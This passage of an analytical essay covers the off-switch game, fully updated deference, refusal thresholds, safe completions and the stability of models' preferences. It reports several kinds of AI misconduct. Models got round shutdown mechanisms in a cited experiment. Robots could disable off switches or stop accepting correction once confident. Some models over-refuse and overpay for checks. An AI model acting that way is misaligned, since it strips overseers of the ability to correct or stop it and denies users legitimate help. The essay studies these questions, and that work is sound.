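DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju then trained Qwen3.5-9B on worked examples of how to take its accuracy from the prompt, multiply the chance of an error by the error's cost and compare the result with the cost of escalating. The trained model made almost no mistakes, even on film preferences, which weren't in its training. But it hadn't learned how accurate it was, so when the prompts omitted that figure, it made one up, usually between 75% and 85%. At a cost ratio of 4, it then made the right decision only 48 to 68% of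 the time.

The worked examples also leave out the recipient's accuracy. If the recipient were right only 80% of the time, the correct cut-off at this cost ratio would be 0.80 − 0.25 = 0.55, but a model that follows the examples would still use 0.75. A company that trains a model this way needs to be confident that its reviewers are accurate.

An agent can also ask a person for missing information and then carry on with the task. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) measures the share of an agent's questions that are relevant to an obstacle in the task and the share of obstacles that its questions resolve. No model did consistently well on both. The benchmark scores agents by the harmonic mean of the two shares, which implies a penalty for asking. If each relevant question resolves one obstacle, another question raises the expected score only if its chance of resolving a new obstacle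 is more than half the current score. An agent scoring 0.4 should ask if the chance is above 20%, while one scoring 0.8 should ask only if it is above 40%. The implied penalty therefore depends on how well the agent has done so far, which is hard to justify.

*Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (Chu and Huang, 2026) specified a partner's reliability and the costs, so the best choice could be calculated exactly. Each of its 324 scenarios involves three decisions about whether to rely on the partner, check its work or help it. Seven models made the best choice between 81% and 99% of the time, and GPT-5.6 Sol was the most accurate.

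The other models often responded to evidence in the right direction but were too cautious. In one scenario, the best policy is to keep a partner's ordinary contract after a success and switch to a performance contract after a failure. Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 chose the performance contract after a success and an even safer, guaranteed contract after a failure. This pattern could come from placing a constant extra value on protection or from having a low opinion of the partner. In 32 scenarios where checking a partner beforehand cost more than it was worth, Gemini paid for a check in 26 and Sonnet in 29.

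To test whether wrong probability estimates caused the errors, Chu and Huang gave the models the exact probabilities in 24 of the scenarios. This corrected six of Claude Haiku 4.5's eight errors but introduced five new ones, so at least some of the errors came from how the model used the probabilities rather than from how it estimated them.

In their scenarios, relying on someone can also reveal how good they are, a benefit that *q* − *k* omits. In a route-planning task, following one adviser has a slightly higher initial cost than reserving both advisers' routes (1.86 against 1.84), but it shows whether that adviser was right, which reduces the total expected cost over three rounds from 9.28 to 8.68. In 15 scenarios with this structure, Sonnet chose the lower initial cost 14 times and GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Experimenters measuring *v* should therefore use single decisions, because otherwise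 the remainder may include the value of learning about the recipient.

### The off-switch game

The same reasoning applies when the other party can only approve or stop what a system proposes. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies a robot whose goal is to do what is best for a person but which is unsure what that is. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the person decide whether to switch the robot off.

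Suppose the robot thinks that an action has a 60% chance of being worth +10 to the person and a 40% chance of being worth −20. The person knows which it is. The robot's options are worth:

Act: 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2

Switch off: 0

Defer to a faultless person: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that deferring to a perfectly rational person is never worse for a robot than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot assigns some probability to the action being good and some to its being bad. The person will allow the action only when it is good, so the robot has a reason to defer even without built-in respect for the person's authority.

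Real people make mistakes. If the person decides rightly with probability *q* in both cases, deferring is worth

0.6 × *q* × 10 − 0.4 × (1 − *q*) × 20 = 14*q* − 8

This is above 0 only when *q* is greater than 8/14, or about 57%. Below that, the robot does better by switching itself off.

A single error rate may be too pessimistic, since people probably take more care when more is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a formula in which mistakes become rarer as their consequences grow. In one version of this formula, the person would allow the good action 73% of the time and stop the bad one 88% of the time. Deferring would then be worth about 3.4, the same as if the person were right 82% of the time in both cases.

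### Deference that fades with confidence

The robot's reason to defer comes from its uncertainty, so it weakens as the robot becomes more confident:

| Robot's probability that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of deferring to a faultless person | Accuracy the person needs for deferring to be best |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | −2 | 6 | 57% |
| 80% | 4 | 8 | 67% |
| 95% | 8.5 | 9.5 | 90% |
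| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 98% |

If a robot defers to a person who is right 95% of the time when the robot itself is 95% confident, it will stop deferring when its confidence reaches 99%. If asking leaves the person worse off by even 0.5, the robot shouldn't ask at 99% confidence, however good her judgement is.

A capable robot can learn what people want by watching them. Once it has learned all it can, it learns nothing new from their decisions and has no further reason to let them overrule it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, calls this the problem of fully updated deference. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes it as MIRI's reply to Stuart Russell's group at Berkeley, where most of the work on the off-switch game took place. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge a related weakness, which is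 that a robot with other sources of information might disable its off switch and learn from those sources before deciding. *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (2025) models agents that learn from an imperfect supervisor, and these agents stopped accepting correction as they became certain of what the supervisor wanted.

Whether this is harmful depends on whether the robot's confidence is justified. If the action really has a 99% chance of being good, acting is worth 9.7 and deferring to someone who is right 95% of the time is worth about 9.4, so the person should prefer that the robot act. If the robot is 99% confident but the real chance is 60%, acting is worth −2 and deferring to the same person is worth 5.3. The robot still acts, because it calculates that acting is worth more. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) shows more generally that a robot with a wrong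 model of human values can ignore instructions and cause large losses.

A designer could instead make the robot defer more by deliberately keeping it more uncertain than the evidence warrants, but this also makes it less useful, especially when it has many actions to choose from. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot produces the most value when its uncertainty matches the evidence.

In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) argue that uncertainty is necessary for AI safety. In their version of the game, a robot always stays under the supervision of a rational person, but it stays under the supervision of a person with limited rationality only if it models its own uncertainty about what she wants. Meeting this condition may not be enough, because a robot can model its uncertainty and still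 be too confident.

Other proposals don't rely on uncertainty. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) points out that the off-switch result assumes a robot that already tries to serve human interests, which nobody knows how to guarantee. The paper offers a way to modify any goal so that an agent accepts changes to that goal. *The Veto Variable* (2026) treats human override as a cost that doesn't depend on the agent's goal, and mentions Thornley's proposal for agents with incomplete preferences.

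A designer could give deferring a value of its own, *v*, that doesn't shrink as the robot's confidence grows, but any fixed *v* is too small once the stakes are high enough. When the robot is certain that an action is worth 10, deferring to someone who is right 90% of the time is worth 9, so *v* must be more than 1 for the robot to defer. If the action is worth 1,000, *v* must be more than 100.

Benavoli and colleagues therefore propose giving a shutdown instruction absolute priority, so that no gain from a task can outweigh it. The robot prefers to shut down only when someone tells it to, so it has no reason to cause its own shutdown. Absolute priority violates the continuity axiom. If disobeying is worse than any failure at the task, even the smallest chance of disobeying outweighs everything the robot could gain, and no probability of success would make it indifferent between taking that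 chance and avoiding it.

Models in use in 2025 didn't behave as if they had such a priority. Benavoli and colleagues describe an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues in which Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes got round a shutdown mechanism to finish a task. Most models tested resisted more when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt than when it was in the user's message, even though the system prompt normally takes precedence.

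## The value of refusing a request

A system abstains or defers when its answer may be wrong, but it may refuse even when it has the correct answer, because it is uncertain what the user will do with it. Suppose someone asks the chatbot how much ibuprofen it takes to poison a person. Most people who ask this are worried parents, nurses or crime writers, but a few intend to hurt themselves or someone else, and the chatbot can't tell which users those are.

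### The refusal rule

Complying and refusing each have two possible outcomes:

| | The request is legitimate | The request is harmful |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Comply | *B* | −*H* |
| Refuse | −*C* | 0 |

*B* is the benefit of helping a legitimate user, *C* is the cost of turning one away needlessly (lost time, or the feeling of being under suspicion), and *H* is the harm from helping someone who means harm. If the request is harmful with probability *h*, complying is worth (1 − *h*)*B* − *hH* and refusing is worth −(1 − *h*)*C*. The chatbot should comply when (1 − *h*)(*B* + *C*) is greater than *hH*, which means when

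*h* < (*B* + *C*) / (*B* + *C* + *H*)

This is Pauker and Kassirer's treatment threshold, with refusing in place of treating and harmful intent in place of the disease.

If a system starts refusing at a 2% chance of harm, the rule implies that *H* is 49 times the sum of *B* and *C*. Of 1,000 people who send a message with that chance of harm, 20 mean harm and 980 don't, so refusing turns away 49 legitimate users for each user who means harm, or 99 if the chance is 1%.

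The threshold reveals only the sum of *B* and *C*. A developer who thinks the answer is useful and a refusal harmless can have the same threshold as one who thinks the answer is useless and a refusal insulting.

*H* is only the harm that the reply adds. If anyone can find the toxic dose with a quick search, refusing prevents little, so *H* is small even though a poisoning is terrible. *C* depends on how the system refuses. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a method that makes a model's refusals more explanatory and constructive without moving its refusal boundary. By the rule, the boundary should move when refusals improve. With *B* = 1, *C* = 1 and *H* = 98, the threshold is 2%. If better refusals cut *C* to 0, the threshold falls to about 1%, so the system should refuse more often.

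The 2% is also the system's own estimate. If only 0.2% of the people who send such a message mean harm, the system turns away 499 legitimate users for each harmful one. As with abstention, its choices alone don't show whether it weighs harm very heavily or overestimates how many users mean harm.

### What refusal rates imply

System cards, the documents developers publish about new models, report how often a model refuses, but usually not the probability of harm at which it starts refusing. However, a developer can make a model stricter or more lenient, and the setting it chooses gives information about *H*/(*B* + *C*).

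A stricter setting stops more harmful requests and turns away more legitimate ones. Plotting the first share against the second for every possible setting gives the model's detection curve. Suppose that a share π of all requests is harmful (the base rate), and that tightening the setting slightly raises the share of harmful requests refused by Δ*D* and the share of legitimate requests refused by Δ*F*. The change prevents harm worth π × Δ*D* × *H* and costs (1 − π) × Δ*F* × (*B* + *C*). At the best setting the two are equal, so

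*H*/(*B* + *C*) = (1 − π)/π × Δ*F*/Δ*D*

Since Δ*D*/Δ*F* is the slope of the detection curve, the ratio is the odds that a request is legitimate divided by the slope.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 gives two points for each of several models. One is the bare model that programmers reach through the API. The other is the model on the claude.ai website, where a system prompt adds safety instructions. Anthropic tested both in seven languages, without the further safeguards it uses in production:

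| Model | Harmless replies to harmful requests, API and website | Refusals of benign requests, API and website | Extra benign refusals per harmful reply prevented, if 1% of requests are harmful |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 94.67%, 99.53% | 0%, 0.34% | 7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.34%, 98.54% | 0.09%, 0.47% | 17 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 96.94%, 99.54% | 0.01%, 0.59% | 22 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.67%, 99.20% | 0.59%, 1.54% | 37 |

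(The last column follows from the other two. The benign requests in the test all touch on sensitive subjects, so the 1% is a share of sensitive requests and not of everything people ask.)

If Fable 5.1 receives a million sensitive requests, of which 10,000 are harmful, moving from the API setting to the website setting prevents 486 harmful replies and turns away 3,366 more legitimate users. If Anthropic considers that a good trade, its *H* is at least 7 times its *B* + *C*. Finding an upper limit on this ratio would require a stricter setting that Anthropic could have used but rejected.

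The 1% is made up, though, and everything depends on it:

| Share of sensitive requests that are harmful | *H*/(*B* + *C*) is at least | Highest refusal threshold that fits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 0.07 | 93% |
| 10% | 0.6 | 61% |
| 1% | 7 | 13% |
| 0.1% | 70 | 1.4% |
| 0.01% | 700 | 0.14% |

The test can't be used to estimate the base rate of harmful requests, because the testers choose how many harmful and benign prompts to include. The same published rates are therefore consistent with a developer that considers a harmful reply less bad than a needless refusal, or hundreds of times worse. The margins of error in Anthropic's rates add little to this uncertainty, since they could change the bound by a factor of only about 1.4 in either direction.

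A developer could estimate the base rate by labelling real traffic, but this requires guessing each user's intent. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, used a model to sort about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT by intent. They report that its labels were conservative, with some arguably ambiguous prompts labelled malicious. If half of the requests that a classifier labels harmful are innocent, the real base rate is half the estimate and the implied ratio is about twice as high.

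Even with a known base rate, the figures are unreliable evidence of Anthropic's values. The bound for Sonnet 5 is five times the bound for Fable 5.1, but Anthropic seems unlikely to consider the same harm five times as bad when Sonnet causes it. The gap more likely arises because the models respond differently to similar safety instructions. The API setting also isn't quite an alternative that Anthropic rejected, since business customers add their own instructions to it.

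The harm is also milder than the word suggests, because Anthropic grades this test strictly. Many of the replies it marked as failures discouraged drug use but included too much procedural detail, so *H* is an average over replies like these and worse ones. The ratio for weapons could be far higher.

### Better detectors and different trade-offs

Refusal rates can change between successive models because the models get better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, as well as because the developer changes its mind about the value of refusing. On the website, Fable 5.1 refuses 0.34% of benign requests, down from 0.59% for Fable 5, and is equally harmless within the margin of error. Developers would want this improvement whatever their values, so it isn't evidence of a change of mind.

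In a real trade-off between refusing malicious requests and helping with legitimate ones, one rate improves and the other worsens. Anthropic reports in its card for Claude Sonnet 5 that the model refuses malicious cybersecurity requests in its coding tool much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but also refuses more legitimate ones. Claude Opus 5.5 showed the opposite pattern. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), it helped with benign and ambiguous security tasks at the highest rate of the models tested and refused malicious ones at the lowest. That result excludes the production safeguards, so it reflects the model's training more than what Anthropic is willing to release.

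The 2025 cards report similar rates. Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card* gives harmless rates of 98.76% for Opus 4.1 and 97.27% for Opus 4. *Claude Opus 4.5: Model Card, Alignment and Safety*, a commentary on a later card, reports a harmless rate of 99.78% for Opus 4.5 and a benign refusal rate of 0.23%, up from 0.13% for Opus 4.1. Taken at face value, the harmless rate rose by about 1 percentage point from Opus 4.1 to Opus 4.5, and benign refusals rose by 0.1 points. But Anthropic updates its tests, which changes even the scores of old models, so the lower harmless rates in the 2026 cards don't show that Anthropic became more lenient.

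### What developers write about refusing

In its constitution for Claude, which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, Anthropic writes that "unhelpfulness is never trivially 'safe'" and that the risks of excessive caution are "just as real" to it as the risks of harm. It adds that failing to help usually has a downside, though one that is sometimes worth accepting.

This rules out treating *B* + *C* as zero, which would mean refusing at the slightest chance of harm, but it doesn't establish how large the sum is. If "just as real" meant that one needless refusal is as bad as one harmful reply, the refusal threshold would be 50%, and Fable 5.1's website setting would make sense only if at least 6.5% of sensitive requests were harmful. Anthropic more plausibly means that the two kinds of error matter about equally in total, since needless refusals are common and mostly minor while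 serious harms are rare. On that reading, a single harmful reply could still be far worse than a single needless refusal.

In the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) describes harmful instructions as a direct conflict between empowering the user and preventing harm. Under the spec, the model should follow instructions unless they fall into specific categories that call for a refusal or a partial answer. OpenAI therefore weighs harm against benefit mostly when it draws up the categories. Within a category, a rule may apply however likely the user is to be innocent. Some refusals are meant to hold at any odds, and no finite *H* can represent them.

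Both companies' policies also vary by subject, as the rule requires. Anthropic wrote in September 2026 that the cybersecurity classifiers around Fable 5.1 would keep blocking some benign uses "out of an abundance of caution", because the model's abilities had grown. A more capable model can do more damage, so *H* is larger. But Anthropic also says it wants a wider margin while it improves the classifiers, and a developer with an unreliable classifier has to block more legitimate users to get the same protection. It is therefore unclear from the extra refusals how much of the caution comes from a higher *H*.

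### Partial answers

A chatbot can give a partial answer instead of answering fully or refusing. When someone asks about the toxic dose of ibuprofen, it could give the maximum dose printed on the packet, explain the signs of an overdose and say where to get urgent help, but leave out the lethal dose. This gives a worried parent most of what she needs and is of little use to a poisoner.

Suppose a full answer is worth 1 more than a refusal to a legitimate user and does harm of 49 in the wrong hands, while a partial answer is worth 0.6 more than a refusal and does harm of 2. Then:

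| Choice | Best when the chance of harm is |
| --- | --- |
| Full answer | below 0.8% |
| Partial answer | between 0.8% and 23% |
| Refusal | above 23% |

With only two options, the threshold would have been 2%, but it no longer matters, just as a quick database check made the 80% threshold for answering irrelevant. Someone who saw the system start refusing at 23% and applied the two-option rule would conclude that *H* was 3.3 times *B* + *C*, when it is 49 times *B* + *C*.

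OpenAI introduced such answers in GPT-5 under the name "safe completions". Yuan and colleagues explain that OpenAI had previously trained models either to comply fully or to refuse, depending on the user's apparent intent. The new training instead judges the reply. The model first learns to choose between a direct answer, a high-level answer without operational detail, and a refusal that gives a reason and suggests alternatives. OpenAI then rewards each reply to a safety-related prompt with

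reward = helpfulness × safety

where both scores run from 0 to 1. A reply can be helpful either by doing what the user asked or by offering good alternatives.

Oddly, this formula gives a bare refusal little more than a severe violation. The violation earns nothing because it scores 0 for safety, and the refusal earns almost nothing because it scores close to 0 for helpfulness. Suppose a refusal with useful alternatives scores 2/3 for helpfulness and a full answer scores 1. The full answer then earns more on average whenever its chance of being a severe violation is below 1/3. Compared with that refusal, a severe violation loses only twice as much as a safe full answer gains.

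OpenAI gives harm more weight than this calculation suggests, because the calculation uses the chance that the reply breaks OpenAI's policy, not the chance that the user is malicious. The policy can forbid detailed poisoning advice even if 98% of the people asking for it are innocent. OpenAI therefore accounts for harm mostly through the policy, and the reward mainly trains the model to be as useful as the policy allows.

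To test the method, Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a model that differed only in their safety training. Human reviewers rated 90% of the replies from the safe-completion version as safe, against 87% for the version trained to refuse. The reviewers found the safe-completion version more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the other version more helpful in 30%. On malicious prompts, an automatic grader scored the safe-completion version's safe replies more than a point higher for helpfulness than the other version's, on a scale from 1 to 4 where a bare refusal scores 1.

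Safety fell slightly on malicious prompts about illegal activity, though the researchers think the extra failures were mild. Unsafe replies also seem to have become less serious in OpenAI's released models. On prompts about dangerous biology, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe replies carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% for the older o3. The two models differ in many other ways, so safety training may explain only part of the gap.

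Partial answers make refusal rates harder to interpret. A model that replaces refusals with partial answers will refuse less often, even if its developer cares about harm as much as before. Graders also have to decide whether to count a partial answer as a refusal or as compliance. In a new Anthropic test about influence campaigns, a reply that helps with part of a harmful plan counts as harmful even if it doesn't complete the plan.

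### What a model prefers to do

The values above are all the developer's. A model might also have its own preferences about which requests to fulfil, and Anthropic tests for them in its welfare assessments.

Anthropic repeatedly asked Claude Mythos 5.1, which is Fable 5.1 with looser safeguards for approved users, to choose between two tasks from a set of 3,640. It used the choices to give each task an Elo rating, the kind used to rank chess players by their results against each other. The lowest-rated tasks involved covert sabotage, harassment and misinformation, and the highest-rated included reasoning about AI alignment and urgent mathematical problems.

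Like utilities, Elo ratings have no natural zero. The ranking shows that Mythos 5.1 would choose almost anything over sabotage, but not whether it would choose sabotage over doing nothing. A tester can find out by adding "opt out" to the list of choices. If opting out is rated 1,250, the model would usually do a task rated 1,400 but opt out of one rated 1,100.

Anthropic also tested how much Mythos 5.1 would give up to change its own circumstances by offering it a choice between a welfare measure, such as the ability to end conversations, and an improvement for users. In trades against helpfulness, it chose the welfare measure 25% of the time, while the other models tested ranged from 14% to 41%. It almost never accepted harm to people beyond a brief annoyance in exchange for such a measure. These percentages average over many measures, and the model favoured those that gave it information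 or a say in decisions, so they don't show how much it values being able to end a conversation.

Anthropic says that these results may reflect the model's character, its tone, its awareness of being tested or its welfare, and that it can't yet separate these. In interviews, Mythos 5.1 noted in 94% of its responses that it might be answering positively only because of its training. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports that the model raised a similar worry about its self-reports. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 5: Model Welfare*, suspects that Opus 5's good results mostly show that it is the best test-taker.

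### Letting models leave

Watching what a model does when it can leave a conversation avoids some problems with interviews. In *The LLM Has Left The Chat*, Ensign, Sleight and Fish (2025) gave models three ways to leave: calling a tool, writing a set phrase, or answering an inserted question about whether they wanted to leave. They replayed real conversations between people and older chatbots, had three openly published models reply to every user message, and counted the conversations that a model left at least once.

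The models left between 0.28% and 32% of conversations, depending on the model and the method. The researchers think these rates are overestimates. Models left up to four times as often when a different model had written the earlier replies in the conversation, and nobody has fully explained why. About 22% of the exits in response to the inserted question were also false alarms. Correcting for both gives a range of 0.06% to 7%.

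Ensign and colleagues also wrote 1,630 single-message prompts, about 90% of them harmful requests, to compare a wider range of models. The median exit rate was 1.7% for OpenAI's models, 2.2% for Anthropic's and 3.9% for open models. These rates are weak evidence of how often models exit in ordinary use, because the researchers designed the prompts to cover many kinds of exit, not to match how often each occurs.

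Some exits were unrelated to harm. Qwen2.5-7B left after a user correctly pointed out a mistake. Its stated reason was that it no longer trusted itself to give accurate information, which is closer to abstaining than to refusing. Models also left conversations about disgusting subjects or strong emotions. The researchers consider some of these exits undesirable, because people shouldn't be made to feel ashamed for asking about a normal bodily function.

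The researchers conclude that leaving and refusing are distinct, partly because models left up to 13% of real conversations without a corresponding refusal. That figure is approximate because a model that leaves by calling a tool often writes nothing else, so the researchers couldn't see whether it would have refused. They estimated the figure by multiplying the chance of leaving by the chance of not refusing when no exit was available. If a model refuses a prompt half the time and would leave in exactly those cases, the true rate of leaving without refusing is 0, but this calculation gives 25%. The exits over corrected mistakes and disgust are better evidence that leaving and refusing differ.

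An exit rate in a deployed system is even harder to interpret. Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 a tool for ending conversations and instructed it to use the tool only as a last resort, after warning the user and trying many times to redirect them, and never with someone at risk of self-harm. If Opus 4 rarely uses the tool, it may just be following these instructions.

### Opting out as a zero point

A tester can set the value of opting out to 0, as the refusal rule did for a refused harmful request. This is harmless as long as the number is used only to show which tasks a model would choose over opting out.

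Tasks below zero are not necessarily bad for the model. Williams reports that Ren and colleagues, whose work on functional pleasure and pain came up earlier, could call some experiences positive and others negative because they used a technique for finding an absolute zero. Opting out could serve as an absolute zero only if it were neutral for the model, and there are reasons to doubt that it is.

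Leaving also affects the user. A model that values helping might dislike a conversation but stay because leaving would abandon someone who needs an answer. Leaving a distressed user is presumably worse than leaving a spammer, so the zero point would differ between conversations. The option to leave may also have value even if the model never uses it. In interviews, Mythos 5.1 said it wanted to be able to end abusive conversations, but described this as a minimal form of control, not as relief from distress.

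The zero may also depend on the method. In the Elo example, if a reworded opt-out were rated 1,500 instead of 1,250, the task rated 1,400 would go from positive to negative with no change in the model's preferences among the tasks. Ensign and colleagues found something similar. The same model left quite different sets of conversations depending on how it could leave, and moving the inserted question into the system prompt produced yet another pattern. They reply that people's preferences also shift with wording without becoming unimportant. That is fair, but a reference point this unstable is still a poor choice for the zero.

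A tester could check whether opting out is a usable zero point by offering a model several ways out, such as closing the conversation, staying silent for one turn or passing the user to another model. If it is, roughly the same tasks should rank below every way out. Tasks that rank below one and above another can't be clearly classed as having positive or negative value. Tasks at the extremes may still be classifiable, because rewording a given exit method mostly changed how often models left, not which kinds of conversation they left.

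## When a learned agent's preferences are unstable

How a model ranks opting out among its tasks seems to depend on how it can leave, and any measured value of abstention could be similarly sensitive to the setup. Researchers who elicit preferences assume that a model will give the same answer when they repeat the question, reword it, reorder the options, use another method or ask again a year later. If the answer changes, an indifference probability may reflect how they asked the question as much as what the model prefers.

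### Ways of being unstable

Random variation occurs when a model responds differently to an identical prompt. For example, a model told that an answer has a 75% chance of being right might give that answer in six runs out of ten and abstain in the other four. Repeating the prompt largely solves this problem, because the standard error of the 60% answer rate is about 15 percentage points after ten runs but only 1.5 after a thousand.

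Repeating a measurement doesn't remove framing effects, in which a change of wording or layout alters the choice even though the outcomes and their chances stay the same. Suppose a model is indifferent between answering and abstaining at a 0.6 chance of being right when the prompt gives that chance, but at a 0.9 chance of being right when the prompt gives the chance of being wrong. The implied error penalties are 1.5 and 9. In the coverage example, answering all 300 questions that the system had a 70% chance of getting right earns 75 points at the first penalty and loses 600 at the second. Both penalty estimates can be precise, and a researcher who used only one wording would not see that they differ.

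Two methods can also give different values for the same outcome. In a standard gamble, a model might be indifferent between "no answer" and a 0.8 chance of the best outcome with a 0.2 chance of the worst, but rate "no answer" 60 out of 100. People are inconsistent in this way too. Psychologists have studied why for decades, but their corrections may not apply to language models.

A model's preferences conflict across contexts when it acts on different values in different situations, even though the consequences of its answers are the same. For example, it might withhold an answer about ibuprofen at 85% confidence in a quiz but give the same answer at 65% confidence in a friendly chat. A model that answers film questions at 65% confidence but drug questions only at 90% may still have stable values, because wrong answers about drugs do more harm.

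Finally, training can change the preference. If a developer updates a model and its indifference probability falls from 0.8 to 0.65, both measurements may have been correct when researchers made them, but anyone still using 0.8 for the updated model is relying on an outdated value.

### The argument from coherence

The best-known case for stable preferences in language models comes from Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, who argue that value systems have emerged in these models and become more coherent as the models grow. They didn't measure the value of abstaining, but it is tempting to extend their argument:

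1. A large model's choices between pairs of outcomes are coherent.
2. So a single utility function describes what the model values.
3. That function stays the same across wordings, methods and situations.
4. So the position of "no answer" between a wrong answer and a right one tells us when the model will abstain.

The evidence for coherent choices is strong. Mazeika and colleagues showed 23 AI models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and asked which one they would prefer. The models had to answer "A" or "B". For most experiments, the researchers ran each prompt ten times and showed each pair in both orders. They fitted a statistical model in which each outcome has an average utility with some random variation around it, and an AI model picks the better outcome more reliably when the gap between the two averages is larger.

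Larger models were more decisive, and the fitted utilities predicted their remaining choices better. Cycles, in which a model prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, occurred less than 1% of the time in the largest models. Cycles matter for abstention because a model that preferred a right answer to abstaining, abstaining to a wrong answer, and a wrong answer to a right one would have no indifference probability.

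The finding also replicates. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* repeated the procedure with seven newer models and four kinds of outcome, such as policies and the number of lives saved in different countries. Across the 28 combinations of model and outcome type, the fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average, and at least 88.9% in every combination.

### What forced choices hide

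Requiring a model to answer "A" or "B" can make it look more decisive than it would if it had other options. *Mind the Gap* (2026) gave 24 models the additional options "equal preference" and "depends". When the questions asked for stated preferences, the share of these neutral replies ranged from 48.2% to 100%. The paper concludes that forced choices often mask uncertainty or indifference.

Some of those replies are probably sensible. Whether no answer is better than an answer with a 75% chance of being right does depend on the subject, and a model that says so has noticed a gap in the question. A more complete description of the outcomes might get a definite reply. (What neutral and random answers mean for the existence of a preference is a separate matter.)

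Researchers disagree about how to interpret choices that change with the order of the options. When GPT-4o had no clear preference, it tended to pick "A" in either order, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to pick "B". Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as a learned way of expressing indifference. Averaging over both orders turns "always A" into a 50:50 split, and it made the fitted utilities better at predicting held-out choices across many models. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026), which tested how 30 models choose between sooner and later rewards, argues instead that a model whose choice flips with the order is responding to the form of the question and isn't expressing a preference.

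The improved predictions don't show that a model is indifferent when its choice flips with the order, because averaging would also cancel a meaningless bias towards one letter. An abstention experiment could test this better by varying the chance that an answer is right. If the choice flips only between 74% and 76%, it is reasonable to say that the model is indifferent at about 75%. If it flips everywhere from 55% to 95%, indifference can't explain it, since a model that prefers right answers to wrong ones can't value a 55% chance and a 95% chance of being right the same as abstaining. Averaging would hide this failure by producing a 50:50 split across the whole range.

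### One ordering or several

Preferences may also be less coherent than a low rate of cycles suggests. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) tested seven openly published models on four sets of 50 items. The models judged which of two jokes was funnier, which of two people a runaway car should hit, which city was larger and which isotope had the longer half-life. Each pair appeared in four wordings and both orders.

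The researchers examined the strength of the preferences as well as their direction. Suppose a model picks X over Y 70% of the time and Y over Z 80% of the time. If it has one ranking and the same amount of noise for every item, it must pick X over Z at least 80% of the time. A rate of 60% would break this rule without creating a cycle, so the test can detect inconsistencies that a count of cycles would miss. In nearly every combination of model and task, the violations were too large for a single ranking with uniform noise to explain. Significant inconsistency remained when the researchers analyzed one wording and one order at a time.

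A single ranking with uneven noise could still produce that result. A model might prefer Y to Z every time, but vary so much in how it values X that it picks X over Y 63% of the time and X over Z 75% of the time. This breaks the rule even though the model's average ranking is X, Y, Z. The statistical model in *Utility Engineering* allows for uneven noise. It can't explain true cycles, though, and Chawla and colleagues found some. GPT-OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI, chose to sacrifice a male athlete over a male executive and the executive over an old woman, but strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman over the athlete.

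One proposed explanation is that a model draws on several rankings, each coherent by itself, and uses different ones in different runs. A statistical mixture of up to five rankings predicted held-out choices at least as well as a single ranking in most cases. On the runaway-car dilemmas, the effective number of rankings ranged from 1.0 for Gemma 4 31B to 4.9 for DeepSeek-R1 14B.

For abstention, a mixture of thresholds would make the average misleading. If a model used a threshold of 0.6 in half its runs and 0.9 in the other half, it would answer half the time at 75% confidence. A researcher who fitted a smooth curve would therefore report an indifference probability of 0.75, which the model never uses. The raw data would look different from ordinary noise, since the rate of answering would stay at 50% between 0.6 and 0.9 instead of rising steadily.

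The extra rankings may not reflect different values. OLMo 3 7B also had an effective number of 4.9 rankings on city populations, where only one ranking is correct. DeepSeek-R1 put Denver third in two of its rankings and 41st in its main one, which looks like muddled knowledge. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that noise shared between related comparisons could look like several rankings, and that nobody has yet confirmed the rankings by another method, such as examining a model's reasoning or activations. Their method was also less reliable on artificial data with five rankings than with four or fewer, so the figures near five are the least certain.

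### From a ranking to a scale

Even a perfectly coherent ranking of the three outcomes doesn't determine an indifference probability, since the ranking is the same whether that probability is 0.6 or 0.8. *Utility Engineering* does estimate how far apart outcomes are in utility, but it bases this on how consistently a model picks one outcome over another, which may not match how the model weighs gambles.

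Mazeika and colleagues compared the utility a model's choices implied for a gamble with the average utility of the gamble's outcomes. The gap shrank as models became more capable. This is their most direct evidence on abstention. However, a smaller average error over many gambles doesn't guarantee a small error for a gamble between a right and a wrong answer, and at high thresholds an error of 0.02 changes the penalty a lot.

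Researchers can also build a scale from numerical judgements. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such judgements are consistent with one another. The six models in the study estimated a person's preferences, not their own. A chatbot team might use a model to guess its users' values from a short description instead of interviewing them.

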